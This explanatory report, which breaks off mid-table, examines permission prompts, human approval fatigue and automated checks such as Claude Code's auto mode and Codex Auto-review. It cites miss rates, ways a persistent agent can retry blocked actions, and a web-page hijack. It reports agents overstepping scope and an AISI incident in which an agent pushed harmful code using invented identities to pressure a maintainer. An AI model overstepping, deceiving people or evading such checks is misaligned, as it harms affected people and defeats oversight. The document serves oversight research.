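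The agent should ask about the two branches with unique work by name, because she could not undo their deletion. It should also ask before deleting anything on the server, because 21 of the branches there belong to colleagues and it is unclear whether she meant the server at all. In the version that Anthropic describes, the agent listed the server's branches, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic says auto mode would block this because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user might have meant only the branches on her own computer.

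Suppose the server rejects the deletion because the developer's account lacks permission, and the agent finds another password in a configuration file. Using it would cross a trust boundary, since she never gave the agent that password for this task. Deleting an "old" branch could also do more harm than expected, because a branch that nobody has touched for two years may hold the version of the program that a large customer still runs. The agent may not be able to tell that from the branch's name.

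OpenAI's Codex follows a simpler rule in the mode OpenAI recommends for most tasks. According to *权限*, the Chinese edition of OpenAI's permissions guide, Codex can edit files in its workspace and run routine local commands, but asks before it uses the internet or goes outside the workspace. It would therefore have to ask before deleting anything from the server, whoever owned it. But it might delete the two unique branches on the laptop without asking if it treated the deletion as a routine local command. This kind of rule is easier to enforce because software can detect a network connection much more reliably than it can work out what someone meant, but it doesn't protect valuable things inside the workspace.

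### Approving a plan and approving each step

The agent should probably ask the developer a single question before it deletes anything. It could show her the ten branches it proposes to delete, point out the two with unique work, and say that it will leave the server alone. If she agrees, she has approved a plan, rather than approving individual steps as she would if the agent showed her each deletion command and waited.

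Approving a plan takes one decision and shows the user where the work is heading. But the agent writes the plan before it knows everything it will encounter. If the plan also included deleting branches on the server, a colleague might add new work to one of them between the approval and the deletion. Step-by-step approval can catch such changes, but the user may miss what the steps do together. Opening a customer list, copying it into a spreadsheet and sharing a link to the spreadsheet can each look harmless, although together they could expose customer data.

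OpenAI's products combine the two. A user who has given ChatGPT permission to use a website must still approve important actions there separately. For site tools, ChatGPT explains what sensitive information it will share, with whom and why, and asks right before sending it, even if the user has already approved the site or the task. This seems the right time for the second question, because the recipient and the contents aren't known until then.

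A broad approval also becomes less reliable as an agent takes on more work. OpenAI tested dots on 49 tasks in which the permissions or the scope changed partway through. The dots responded correctly in 45, including all 17 in which someone explicitly changed a permission. The other four involved some ambiguity about what the dot could do. In a second test, dots worked through a series of related tasks whose limits often changed without anyone saying so. OpenAI found moderate overstepping in 8.6 per cent of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7 per cent of runs with ten. It found no severe overstepping. Typically, a dot carried information from one task into an unrelated one or edited a shared document. But ten intervening tasks is few for an agent meant to run continuously, and the test does not show what the rate would be after a hundred.

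Delegation causes a related problem. An agent often hands part of its work to a second agent, which receives the first agent's instruction in place of a user's request. Anthropic points out that everything then looks authorised to a check that covers only the second agent's work. Auto mode therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, while it can still be compared with what the user said.

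### When nobody is there to ask

The guide to the cloud browser describes nothing like ChatGPT agent's watch mode, and presents ChatGPT's ability to continue after the user has closed the computer as an advantage. ChatGPT pauses when it needs information, a sign-in or confirmation. Developers who build agents on Anthropic's platform can also make them pause by choosing the "always ask" setting in Anthropic's *Permission policies*, under which the agent's session waits until someone approves the action.

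Waiting is safe only if the agent stops at a good point. An agent that is changing a flight might cancel the old ticket and then wait all night for approval to buy the new one, while the last seats sell. It should ask before the first step it cannot undo, even if a later step costs more. As a further safeguard, Shavit and colleagues suggested that agents running unattended could stop after a set period until a person has reviewed their work and authorised them to continue.

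Claude Code's auto mode is designed to avoid waiting for the user. When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction not to work around the block, then looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, it stops and hands the decision to a person. If it is running in the background and cannot reach anyone, the process ends. This may leave work unfinished, which is usually better than causing damage, but stopping halfway through moving a database could itself leave the database unusable.

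Organisations can also decide in advance that an agent doesn't need approval to act. OpenAI's *ChatGPT workspace agents for Enterprise and Business* says that these agents ask by default before making any change through a connected app, but that some apps can be set to "Never ask". OpenAI advises care where an agent can send, edit, post or delete content. "Never ask" may be reasonable for an agent that adds rows to an internal spreadsheet with a backup. It is much harder to justify for one that emails customers, because the customers bear part of the risk and had no say in the setting.

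## Do people catch harmful actions when asked to approve them?

A permission prompt prevents harm only if the person reading it notices that something is wrong. In an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, people noticed the problem about one time in seven.

### What 1,053 testers did

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and answered permission prompts. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one routine prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

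The testers blocked the command 143 times (13.6 per cent). The automated check in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0 per cent). Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers blocked 6 that the check allowed. The rest of the table can be calculated from these figures.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
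| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both the tester and the check, the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6 per cent. That is about half a percentage point more than the check alone and 76 points more than the tester alone.

The testers did especially badly on the commands that the check missed, which is where a second safeguard is most useful. They blocked only 5.2 per cent of those 116 commands, compared with 14.6 per cent of the commands that the check blocked. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the check's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 instead of 6. Some commands were probably harder for both people and the check to recognise as dangerous. An organisation that multiplies the two miss rates to estimate its residual risk would therefore slightly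 underestimate it.

The testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17 per cent early on to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's attention after many routine approvals. Part of the drop could have another cause, because people who click quickly get through more prompts, and Anthropic does not report how it chose when to show the dangerous command. Fatigue also can't explain most of the failure, since testers approved about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

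### How far to trust the result

The testers had nothing of their own to lose. A programmer may well read a command that would delete her own work more carefully than someone paid to try out a tool. Some testers may also have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage, which would make their approval a reasonable guess rather than an oversight. However, knowing that somebody was evaluating them should, if anything, have made them more careful.

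Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome. It published the experiment in the announcement that made auto mode the default, and auto mode lets customers run Claude for longer without stopping. The announcement does not list the dangerous commands, so an outsider cannot judge how obvious they were. It also does not give a false positive rate for the testers or the check in the experiment.

These doubts affect the exact figure more than the overall finding, because the testers would have had to catch more than six times as many commands as they did to match the check.

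People did much better in an independent experiment, though under easier conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group of 34 had to approve or deny every action. They blocked 59.6 per cent of the actions that overstepped and only about 6 per cent of the necessary ones, so they were clearly telling the two apart.

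The 59.6 per cent and the 13.6 per cent measure different things. Yan's prompts explained each action in plain language, including the money, data or recipient involved. More than a third of the actions were oversteps, so participants had a reason to stay alert, and they made only 18 decisions, at about eight seconds each. Some oversteps were harmless enough that a sensible person might welcome them. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it post publicly that they were travelling. Even with clear prompts and a short session, participants approved four in ten of the actions they had never asked for.

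Yan tested two ways of asking users for approval less often, and neither improved on asking every time. In one, an AI model let some actions through and referred ten to the user, including all seven oversteps, but users approved 46 per cent of those oversteps. In the other, people set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the oversteps they were asked about. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, so a user's sense of control is poor evidence that the control works.

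### What happens with real prompts

In ordinary use of Claude Code, people approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. An earlier article by Anthropic put the figure at 93 per cent. A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless, because if one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9 per cent of all commands. The rate is worrying only when considered with the experiment, in which people kept approving even when the command was plainly bad.

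Users reject 39 per cent of Claude's plans, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely, which is plausible because a plan is written in ordinary language and arrives before the work starts. But people also have more to disagree with in a plan, and someone who rejects one may only want a different approach. The 39 per cent therefore does not show that users would spot a dangerous step in a plan.

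Many users avoid the prompts. As of June 2026, about half of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Sixty-two per cent had at some point switched permission checks off or told Claude not to ask again about commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. If dangerous commands were spread evenly across sessions, and users caught 13.6 per cent of those they saw, prompts would have stopped about one in ten dangerous commands.

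*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents handle files, examined 290 user reports of problems and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the agent had advance approval for everything it did, which users call "YOLO mode". Some of these users knowingly accepted the risk to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

In 31 reports, the prompt didn't include enough information for the user to judge the request. For example, an agent may ask to run a file called "setup.py", which looks like a routine installation step. Approving the request authorises whatever the file contains, but the prompt doesn't show the contents, so even a user who reads it carefully can't tell whether running the file is safe.

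### Why careful people approve without looking

People could approve a harmful action for several reasons. One is habituation, where people stop paying attention to a warning because they have seen it so often. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites studies of browser warnings and of Android phones, where users paid limited attention to permission requests and often did not understand them. Another is automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes instead of using one's own judgement. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. Earlier research on automation also found that people monitor a machine less closely when they are busy with something else, as people using an agent usually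 are.

Anthropic's experiment cannot separate these causes. A tester who approved the dangerous command may have stopped reading the prompts, or may have read the command and assumed that Claude had a good reason for it. Showing fewer prompts should help people who have stopped reading, but would do little for those who assume Claude has a good reason.

Even developers who review code carefully often seem to approve their agents' actions without close review. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and asked how often they approved seven kinds of action without close review. Sixty-four per cent often did so for at least one kind. Among developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, the figure was 61 per cent, which was not statistically different from the figure for the other developers. These developers apparently think the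 code is what needs checking, but an agent can write good code and still read a password or delete a database.

Of the developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some kind of action without looking closely, compared with 43 per cent of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. Developers who give agents the most freedom may also see the most go wrong, so the result does not show that knowledge makes people careless. But it gives little support to the idea that a company can fix the problem by warning its staff. More troubling, the 65 developers who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving without close review more often than the others for six of the seven kinds of action.

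The survey records only what people say they do, and its sample does not represent developers in general. The researchers kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, rushed answers and suspected bots. Often approving actions without close review may also be sensible in some cases. Thirty-six per cent often approved internet access or connected tools this way, which might be harmless for someone looking up documentation. Twenty-one per cent often did the same when an agent requested permission to read passwords or other sensitive files, which is harder to excuse.

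Passi and Singh argue that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people grow complacent. Suppose a developer answers 100 prompts a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous. She would see a dangerous prompt every ten working days and, if she caught them at the testers' average rate, stop one about every 15 weeks. If the agent became ten times safer, she would see a dangerous prompt about twice a year. Her work would be safer overall, but she would get almost no practice at recognising dangerous prompts.

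### Do experienced users watch instead?

Approving each action is only one way to supervise an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions and found that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people who had used it around ten times. A turn lasts from when Claude starts work until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.

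Anthropic interprets this as a change of method. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, people can oversee an agent well without approving every action, as long as they can intervene when it matters. The Decoder, a technology news site, read the same figures more sceptically, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit the data, since the rate nearly doubled but experienced users still let about 91 per cent of turns run without interruption.

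People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent), or because it was slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent). Others had received enough help already, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Wu and colleagues similarly found that 65 per cent of their developers intervened when the agent misunderstood the task, but only 34 per cent did so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. People evidently watch their agents mostly to keep the work on course. The 9 per cent interruption rate is therefore a poor guide to how many dangerous actions they would catch, which neither study measured.

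There are other possible explanations for the trend. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so everybody started in that mode and could only move away from it. Software is also unusually easy to supervise in this way because a programmer can test the result. Someone who uses an agent for legal or medical work may need as much expertise to check the answer as to produce it.

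People also seem to supervise agents less on more complex tasks. Anthropic looked at individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models, and found some human involvement in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones. Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower.

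### A reviewer who did stop an agent

People sometimes catch a harmful action even when an agent pressures them to approve it. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could hack when given internet access and run without the developers' filters against cyber misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents went beyond the exercise in 10 of 122 runs and took action against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted harmful code to a public software project. It invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but he refused. AISI found no evidence that anyone came to harm.

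SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that the maintainer had help from a student in Texas, who had warned him about the contribution. The student did not know he was arguing with an AI agent, and he began to doubt himself when two of the agent's accounts disputed his warning. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed that he had been right.

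These two people were in a different position from Anthropic's testers. They were looking at one unusual request rather than the fifty-first routine one, and the maintainer's own project was at stake. They did not have to decide within seconds. They could examine the code, and the student could test it when the argument became confusing. He also had help from an AI tool, so the case does not show unaided human judgement outperforming a machine.

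One success cannot establish a catch rate, partly because harmful contributions that reviewers accept may never come to light. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. Its staff were not watching the agents as they worked. The activity began on 25 July, and staff learned of it on 28 July, when a security system flagged unusual data leaving the network. They stopped every run within an hour, which suggests that a person with a clear alert and the authority to act can be very effective.

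### Whose job is it to make oversight possible?

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in 2025, it told users "you're always in control". Passi and Singh, in their 2026 report for the research institute Data & Society, cite this as an example of a developer treating the user as the safety mechanism. They argue that companies that build agents must first make those agents possible to supervise. Adding a confirmation prompt is easier than giving a usable account of what an agent has done, and the market rewards products that finish the job without interruptions.

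They ask builders for tools that connect a result to the steps behind it. A user might click on a figure in a report to see which data the agent used and what it did with them. An expert on a high-stakes task may need the full record, while a beginner may be better served by an alert and a short summary. Organisations that use agents should also decide who can halt an agent or withdraw its access, and count the hours spent on review as part of the job instead of adding them to a full workload.

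Passi and Singh did not test whether such tools would raise the share of harmful actions that people catch. Other studies offer some indirect support. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected the exact code changes an agent had made less often let through four kinds of action, including destructive commands and reading sensitive files. This is a correlation, and careful people may do both. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115, recommend that prompts show an action's consequences and whether it can be reversed. They also warn software makers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since the user may only have been tired. They want users to be able to reject a whole approach, so that an agent told not to delete a folder doesn't try to delete it with a different command.

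The evidence on approvals matters for how regulators write rules requiring human oversight. Anthropic argues against making people approve every action because it would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells autonomous agents, so this position suits its business, but its own experiment, Yan's results and the developers' survey all support it. These findings don't show that people should approve nothing. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on, and concedes that for somebody who checks every action carefully, switching to its automated check is "arguably a regression".

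It is hard to keep such reviews rare enough that people take them seriously. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of the actions in its sample from other companies' agents were irreversible. An agent that asked only before those would interrupt its user about once in 125 actions. Even that wouldn't guarantee careful review, given how many oversteps Yan's participants approved in a session of 18. An organisation that relies on human approval could test how well it works by repeating Anthropic's method on its own staff. It would occasionally replace the text of a prompt with a dangerous command that can't run, then count how many people stop it.

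## Can an automated check replace the person who approves?

If people approve most of the dangerous commands, a company can have a second AI model decide instead. Anthropic does this with auto mode in Claude Code, and OpenAI does it with Auto-review in Codex. In the companies' own tests, both checks stop most but not all harmful actions. They do much worse when the user has not made clear what the agent may access or change.

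### How auto mode decides

Suppose a developer using Claude Code in auto mode asks it to find out why her team's search page is slow and fix it. Claude starts by reading files and searching the code, which needs no check because it changes nothing. Commands she has already allowed with a narrow rule, such as running one particular test, also need no check. Auto mode ignores any rule broad enough to let almost any program run, because otherwise the most dangerous commands would skip the check.

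Claude then edits the search code. Edits inside the project also go ahead without a check, because she can undo them. The exceptions are edits to a few protected files, such as those that hold Claude Code's own settings.

Most other actions go to the check, including commands, web requests and changes outside the project. The check starts with a fast filter, which answers yes or no without reasoning. Anthropic instructs it to block if in doubt. If the filter allows the action, the action runs. If the filter flags it, a slower second stage reasons about the same information before deciding. For example, the filter might flag Claude's attempt to delete a folder of temporary results, and the second stage might allow the deletion because Claude created the folder a few minutes earlier.

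The check receives the developer's messages and Claude's actions, but not Claude's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages Claude has read. Anthropic left out the explanations so that Claude's arguments could not lead to a bad decision, and the files and pages because they might contain hidden instructions. Without this material, the check can't always determine where a detail came from. If Claude cancels "job abc123" and the developer never mentioned that job, the check can't determine whether Claude found the ID in a list or made it up.

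Anthropic also tried a version that received everything, but it was worse at catching overeager actions, in which an agent trying to help goes further than its user would approve. A version that didn't receive the user's messages missed the fewest of these actions, but it blocked others that users had plainly asked for.

The developer can override most blocks with a specific instruction. Under Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, asking Claude to "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, which overwrites the history on the server, but asking it to "force-push this branch" does. Anthropic designed the check never to approve leaking private code or passwords to an outside service, even if the developer asks. To send them, she would have to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

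"Never" describes the instruction that Anthropic gives the check, and a model can misapply an instruction. If the developer's settings forbid a command, the ban is firmer because ordinary software enforces it before the check is involved. A ban that she only mentions in conversation, such as "don't push until I've reviewed it", is less reliable. The check will enforce it, but according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the ban can disappear if Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops that message.

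### What happens after repeated blocks

If auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the developer, and auto mode resumes if she approves the action. This limit is a backstop against an agent that keeps trying to do something its user would not want.

Since March, Anthropic has weakened the backstop for runs with no person present, such as overnight jobs. Reaching the limit no longer ends the run. Claude can keep working, but the blocked action still does not run. This avoids losing a night's work to a few false alarms, but it also gives a persistent agent unlimited attempts. If each attempt had an independent 17 per cent chance of getting past the check (the miss rate in one of Anthropic's tests), an agent that tried ten versions of a harmful action would have about an 84 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The real figure should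 be lower because similar attempts tend to fail together, but a limit on attempts still matters most when no person is monitoring the run.

Unattended runs of Claude Code start in manual mode by default, so somebody has to choose auto mode. In manual mode, Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless a rule or another program has approved it. Auto mode also blocks an action if the automated check fails to give a usable answer.

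### What Anthropic's March tests found

Anthropic published three sets of results when it introduced auto mode in March 2026. All the real actions in them came from its own employees' use of Claude Code.

| Test | Fast filter alone | With the second look |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions: wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

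The second look reviews only the actions that the filter has blocked, so it reduces false alarms but can't correct the filter's misses, and it adds a miss whenever it wrongly releases a harmful action. The filter blocked about 850 of the 10,000 ordinary actions, and the second look released about 810 of those (95 per cent). The filter missed 18 of the 1,000 leaks, and the second look released about 39 of the leaks that the filter had caught (4 per cent).

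Anthropic therefore accepted about three times as many missed leaks in exchange for far fewer interruptions. That seems reasonable for a tool that people use all day. With the filter alone, an agent would almost certainly run into a false block within 100 actions, and adding the second look reduces that chance to about one in three.

The 17 per cent figure, which Anthropic calls "the honest number", represents about 9 misses in 52 cases of overeager actions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent (a 95 per cent confidence interval).

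The 52 cases are also not a random sample, because Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or a later review had flagged it. They leave out harmful actions that nobody noticed, which may be harder for a model to detect too. Anthropic used the same cases to tune the fast filter, so the check might do worse on new ones.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of changes to a program) as permission to force-push. In other cases it gave too much weight to the user's earlier approval of a similar action. Anthropic tried rewording the check's instructions, but found no fix that did more good than harm.

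### Evidence since March

Apollo Research later spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work, and showed Anthropic some of the attacks that succeeded. Anthropic then gave the check more facts about what it was protecting, such as whether a code repository is public, and the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

That result combines attacks that Anthropic had seen with others that Apollo kept secret. On the secret attacks, the improved check caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2 per cent of those it had previously caught. If the miss rate on the secret attacks had also started at 12 per cent, it would have fallen to about 8 per cent, so most of the improvement seems to carry over to new attacks. But these were deliberate attacks, so the result doesn't show how far the 17 per cent miss rate for overeager actions has fallen,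 and Anthropic's August announcement gave no new figure for those.

A researcher has since got past the check, according to *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic replied that auto mode was working as designed, because it is meant to reduce risk, not to guarantee security.

Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. It took sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to such analysis. An AI model graded each session on how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a live database, for example, would score 7 out of 10 for severity. In 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of the auto mode sessions, the agent took an action at least that harmful that the user had not explicitly requested.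 Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many less harmful sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, of which 63 did serious harm. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all 63 seriously harmful ones in each mode, the shares would be 6.3 and 2.4 per cent even though the two modes were equally dangerous. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions its systems flagged in each mode.

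Auto mode was also optional at the time, so the people who chose it may have been more experienced or had safer tasks. On the other hand, auto mode lets Claude work for longer without stopping. If auto mode sessions contained more actions, each session gave Claude more chances to do harm, which would make the lower figure more impressive.

Using a model to grade the sessions adds another uncertainty. Random grading mistakes would affect both groups and would not normally create a gap between them, but a weakness that the grader shared with the check could. The check's typical mistake is to infer consent that the user did not give. If the grader made the same mistake, it would record the resulting harm as something the user had requested, and auto mode would look safer than it was. Anthropic does not say whether people verified any of the grades. The comparison favours auto mode, but it is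 weaker evidence than the experiment with 1,053 testers, in which the people and the check judged the same commands.

Individual cases show that the check can prevent serious damage. At Anthropic, it stopped Claude from shutting down processes across about two thousand pods (units of running software) and deleting training jobs that were using hundreds of graphics chips. Gusto, a payroll company, found at least one block in about 10 per cent of its sessions. Anthropic presents this as evidence that auto mode is useful without slowing down legitimate work, but the figure doesn't show how many blocks were correct.

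### How Codex Auto-review differs

OpenAI released Auto-review in April 2026. Codex normally needs its user's approval to go outside its sandbox, which confines it to its workspace and keeps it off the internet. With Auto-review, a separate Codex agent reviews the request for approval instead of the user.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate how automated review reduces requests for human approval, using 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to review. Auto-review approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of the refused cases and asked its user in the other three. With manual approval, it would have had to ask its user about all 720.

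Auto-review caught 90.3 per cent of the overeager actions in OpenAI's test. Its miss rate of 9.7 per cent is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 17 per cent, because OpenAI's cases were synthetic and Anthropic's came from real sessions. OpenAI also compared Auto-review's decisions on a sample of real requests with what users had approved, and found that Auto-review approved 99.1 per cent of the sample. Because users approve requests so readily, some of the refusals counted as friction may have been correct.

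| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions it reviews | Most commands, web requests and changes outside the project | Requests to go beyond the sandbox |
| What the check receives | The user's messages and the agent's actions | The same, plus the agent's visible updates and the results of its actions |
| Limit on refusals | Three in a row or 20 in a session | Three in a row or 10 of the last 50 in one turn |
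| At the limit | Claude Code asks the user, or carries on without the action if nobody is there | Codex stops the turn |
| How a user can override it | A specific instruction clears most blocks | The user approves one exact action for one retry, which Auto-review may refuse again |

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the limits and overrides for Codex. OpenAI's approach relies more on the sandbox and less on a model's judgement, so it does not review what the agent does inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues caution that Auto-review does not defend against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, since such a model could make a harmful request look harmless. Claude Code users can get some of both protections by combining auto mode with a sandbox.

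### When the user's request is vague

An independent test in November found much higher miss rates. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code 128 maintenance tasks, deliberately worded to leave their limits unclear. One task was to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets, without specifying whose. The answer key permitted deleting only the user's own files, but the agent also tried to delete a colleague's, and the check approved it.

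| Agent | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked | Out-of-scope actions approved once the user stated the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) | 8% |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) | 20–26% |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) | 20% |

None of the three checks blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorised ones. The figures can't be used to rank the products fairly, because each check judged only its own agent's actions. They are also imprecise. When Yang and colleagues put the same 24 actions to Claude Code's check three times, it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

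The checks had little chance of getting most of these decisions right, because 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. The user might have known those rules. A person who writes a vague request often knows which files belong to colleagues, and could say so if the agent asked. A separate model without that knowledge cannot fully replace the user, however well it reasons.

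The results with stronger models support this. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at recognising risk and what the user wanted. But when Yang and colleagues gave Codex's check a stronger model, it approved 82 of the 84 out-of-scope actions, compared with 77 for the usual model in the same test. Claude Code's check missed only one of 24 such actions with Claude Opus 5.5, but only because the model refused to take part in any of the second looks and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. The check also wrongly blocked 134 of a separate set of 224 authorised actions, up from 23.

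Stating the limits in each request helped much more. Yang and colleagues added a sentence saying, for example, that the agent could delete only files that belonged to the user and to a particular part of the program. The checks then missed far fewer out-of-scope actions and wrongly blocked fewer authorised ones. When the agents repeated the tasks with these limits, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

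The researchers took these limits from the answer key, so they were complete and correct. Ordinary users would forget some. An agent could ask about the missing limits, but Anthropic designed auto mode to encourage Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. That makes sense for a long unattended job, but it removes one of the few ways to give the check the limits the user left out.

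Even clear limits don't help if the check can't tell what an action will affect. In a common test with several models, the check still missed 60 per cent of out-of-scope job cancellations after being told the limits, because a command to cancel a numbered job doesn't show who owns it. The miss rate fell to 4 per cent when the researchers also showed the check the results of the agent's earlier actions. Anthropic withholds these results from its own check to protect it from hidden instructions, and the researchers did not test for such instructions. Claude Code now supplies some facts itself, such as whether a command would destroy unsaved work, which gives the check some of the missing information without exposing it to everything the agent has read.

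### What should the check be compared with?

Anthropic wrote in March that whether a 17 per cent miss rate is acceptable "depends on what you're comparing against". The automated check is a large improvement for someone who would otherwise run Claude Code with no checks, but it may be worse than careful human review of every action.

This argument suited auto mode at first. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it in March as an optional preview on the Team plan, for people who might otherwise skip permission checks, and still advised them to use it in an isolated environment. On 14 August auto mode became the default in Claude Code for the Pro, Max and Team plans (Hall, *PSA*, 2026). On 22 October Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week. In current versions of Claude Code, interactive sessions start in auto mode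 on every plan unless somebody has chosen otherwise, except in organisations that use Anthropic's settings for the US health-privacy law HIPAA.

A default also applies to people who would have kept the checks on and read each prompt. Anthropic therefore changed its comparison from having no checks to an average user who clicks through prompts. The experiment with testers is strong evidence that auto mode beats that average. But suppose one user in five reads carefully and catches 95 per cent of dangerous actions, while the others catch 5 per cent. Together they would catch 23 per cent. A check that catches 83 per cent would be much better overall, but for the careful users it would miss more than three times as many dangerous actions as they would miss themselves. If those users look after hospital databases and the others mostly write hobby projects, the average would be a poor guide to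 the harm.

Agents may also attempt more when nobody has to approve each step. Anthropic reports that business users who adopted auto mode completed about 25 per cent more pull requests. A rough comparison suggests that the extra work is unlikely to cancel out the benefit of using the check. The testers missed 86 per cent of dangerous commands, about five times the check's miss rate on real overeager actions, so an agent monitored by the check would have to attempt about five times as many dangerous actions to do as much harm. If the check's true miss rate is 30 per cent, the agent would still have to attempt nearly three times as many.

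A check that outperforms the average user may still let through too much harm. Suppose Claude Code's check reviews a million actions a day and one in 10,000 is dangerous. At the March error rates, it would stop 83 dangerous actions and let 17 through, while also blocking about 4,000 harmless ones. Few people would object if the 17 destroyed temporary files, but if they exposed customers' records, they would not be acceptable just because an average user would have let 86 through. Anthropic has published neither the number of dangerous actions that its users' agents attempt nor a limit on how many may get through.

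Users can leave some actions to the automated check and approve others themselves. In Claude Code, for example, a developer can require her own approval before each push to the server while auto mode handles everything else. She would see fewer prompts, and when reviewing a push she could still use what she knows about her colleagues' work but didn't include in her request.

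## When must a company's own staff step in?

Permission prompts and automated checks guard against an agent's mistakes, but they are of little use when the user is planning to hurt somebody or is in danger themselves. In those cases, AI companies have reviewers who can read a conversation, close an account or call the police. Staff may also need to stop an agent when the person who started it is asleep, or is too keen to finish the task to step in.

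### From an automated flag to a call to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) explains how a ChatGPT conversation can lead the company to contact the police. Automated systems look for signs of harm in what users write and how they behave. Trained reviewers then read the flagged conversations in context, because a crime novelist and a would-be attacker may type the same sentence.

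| Step | Trigger | What happens |
|---|---|---|
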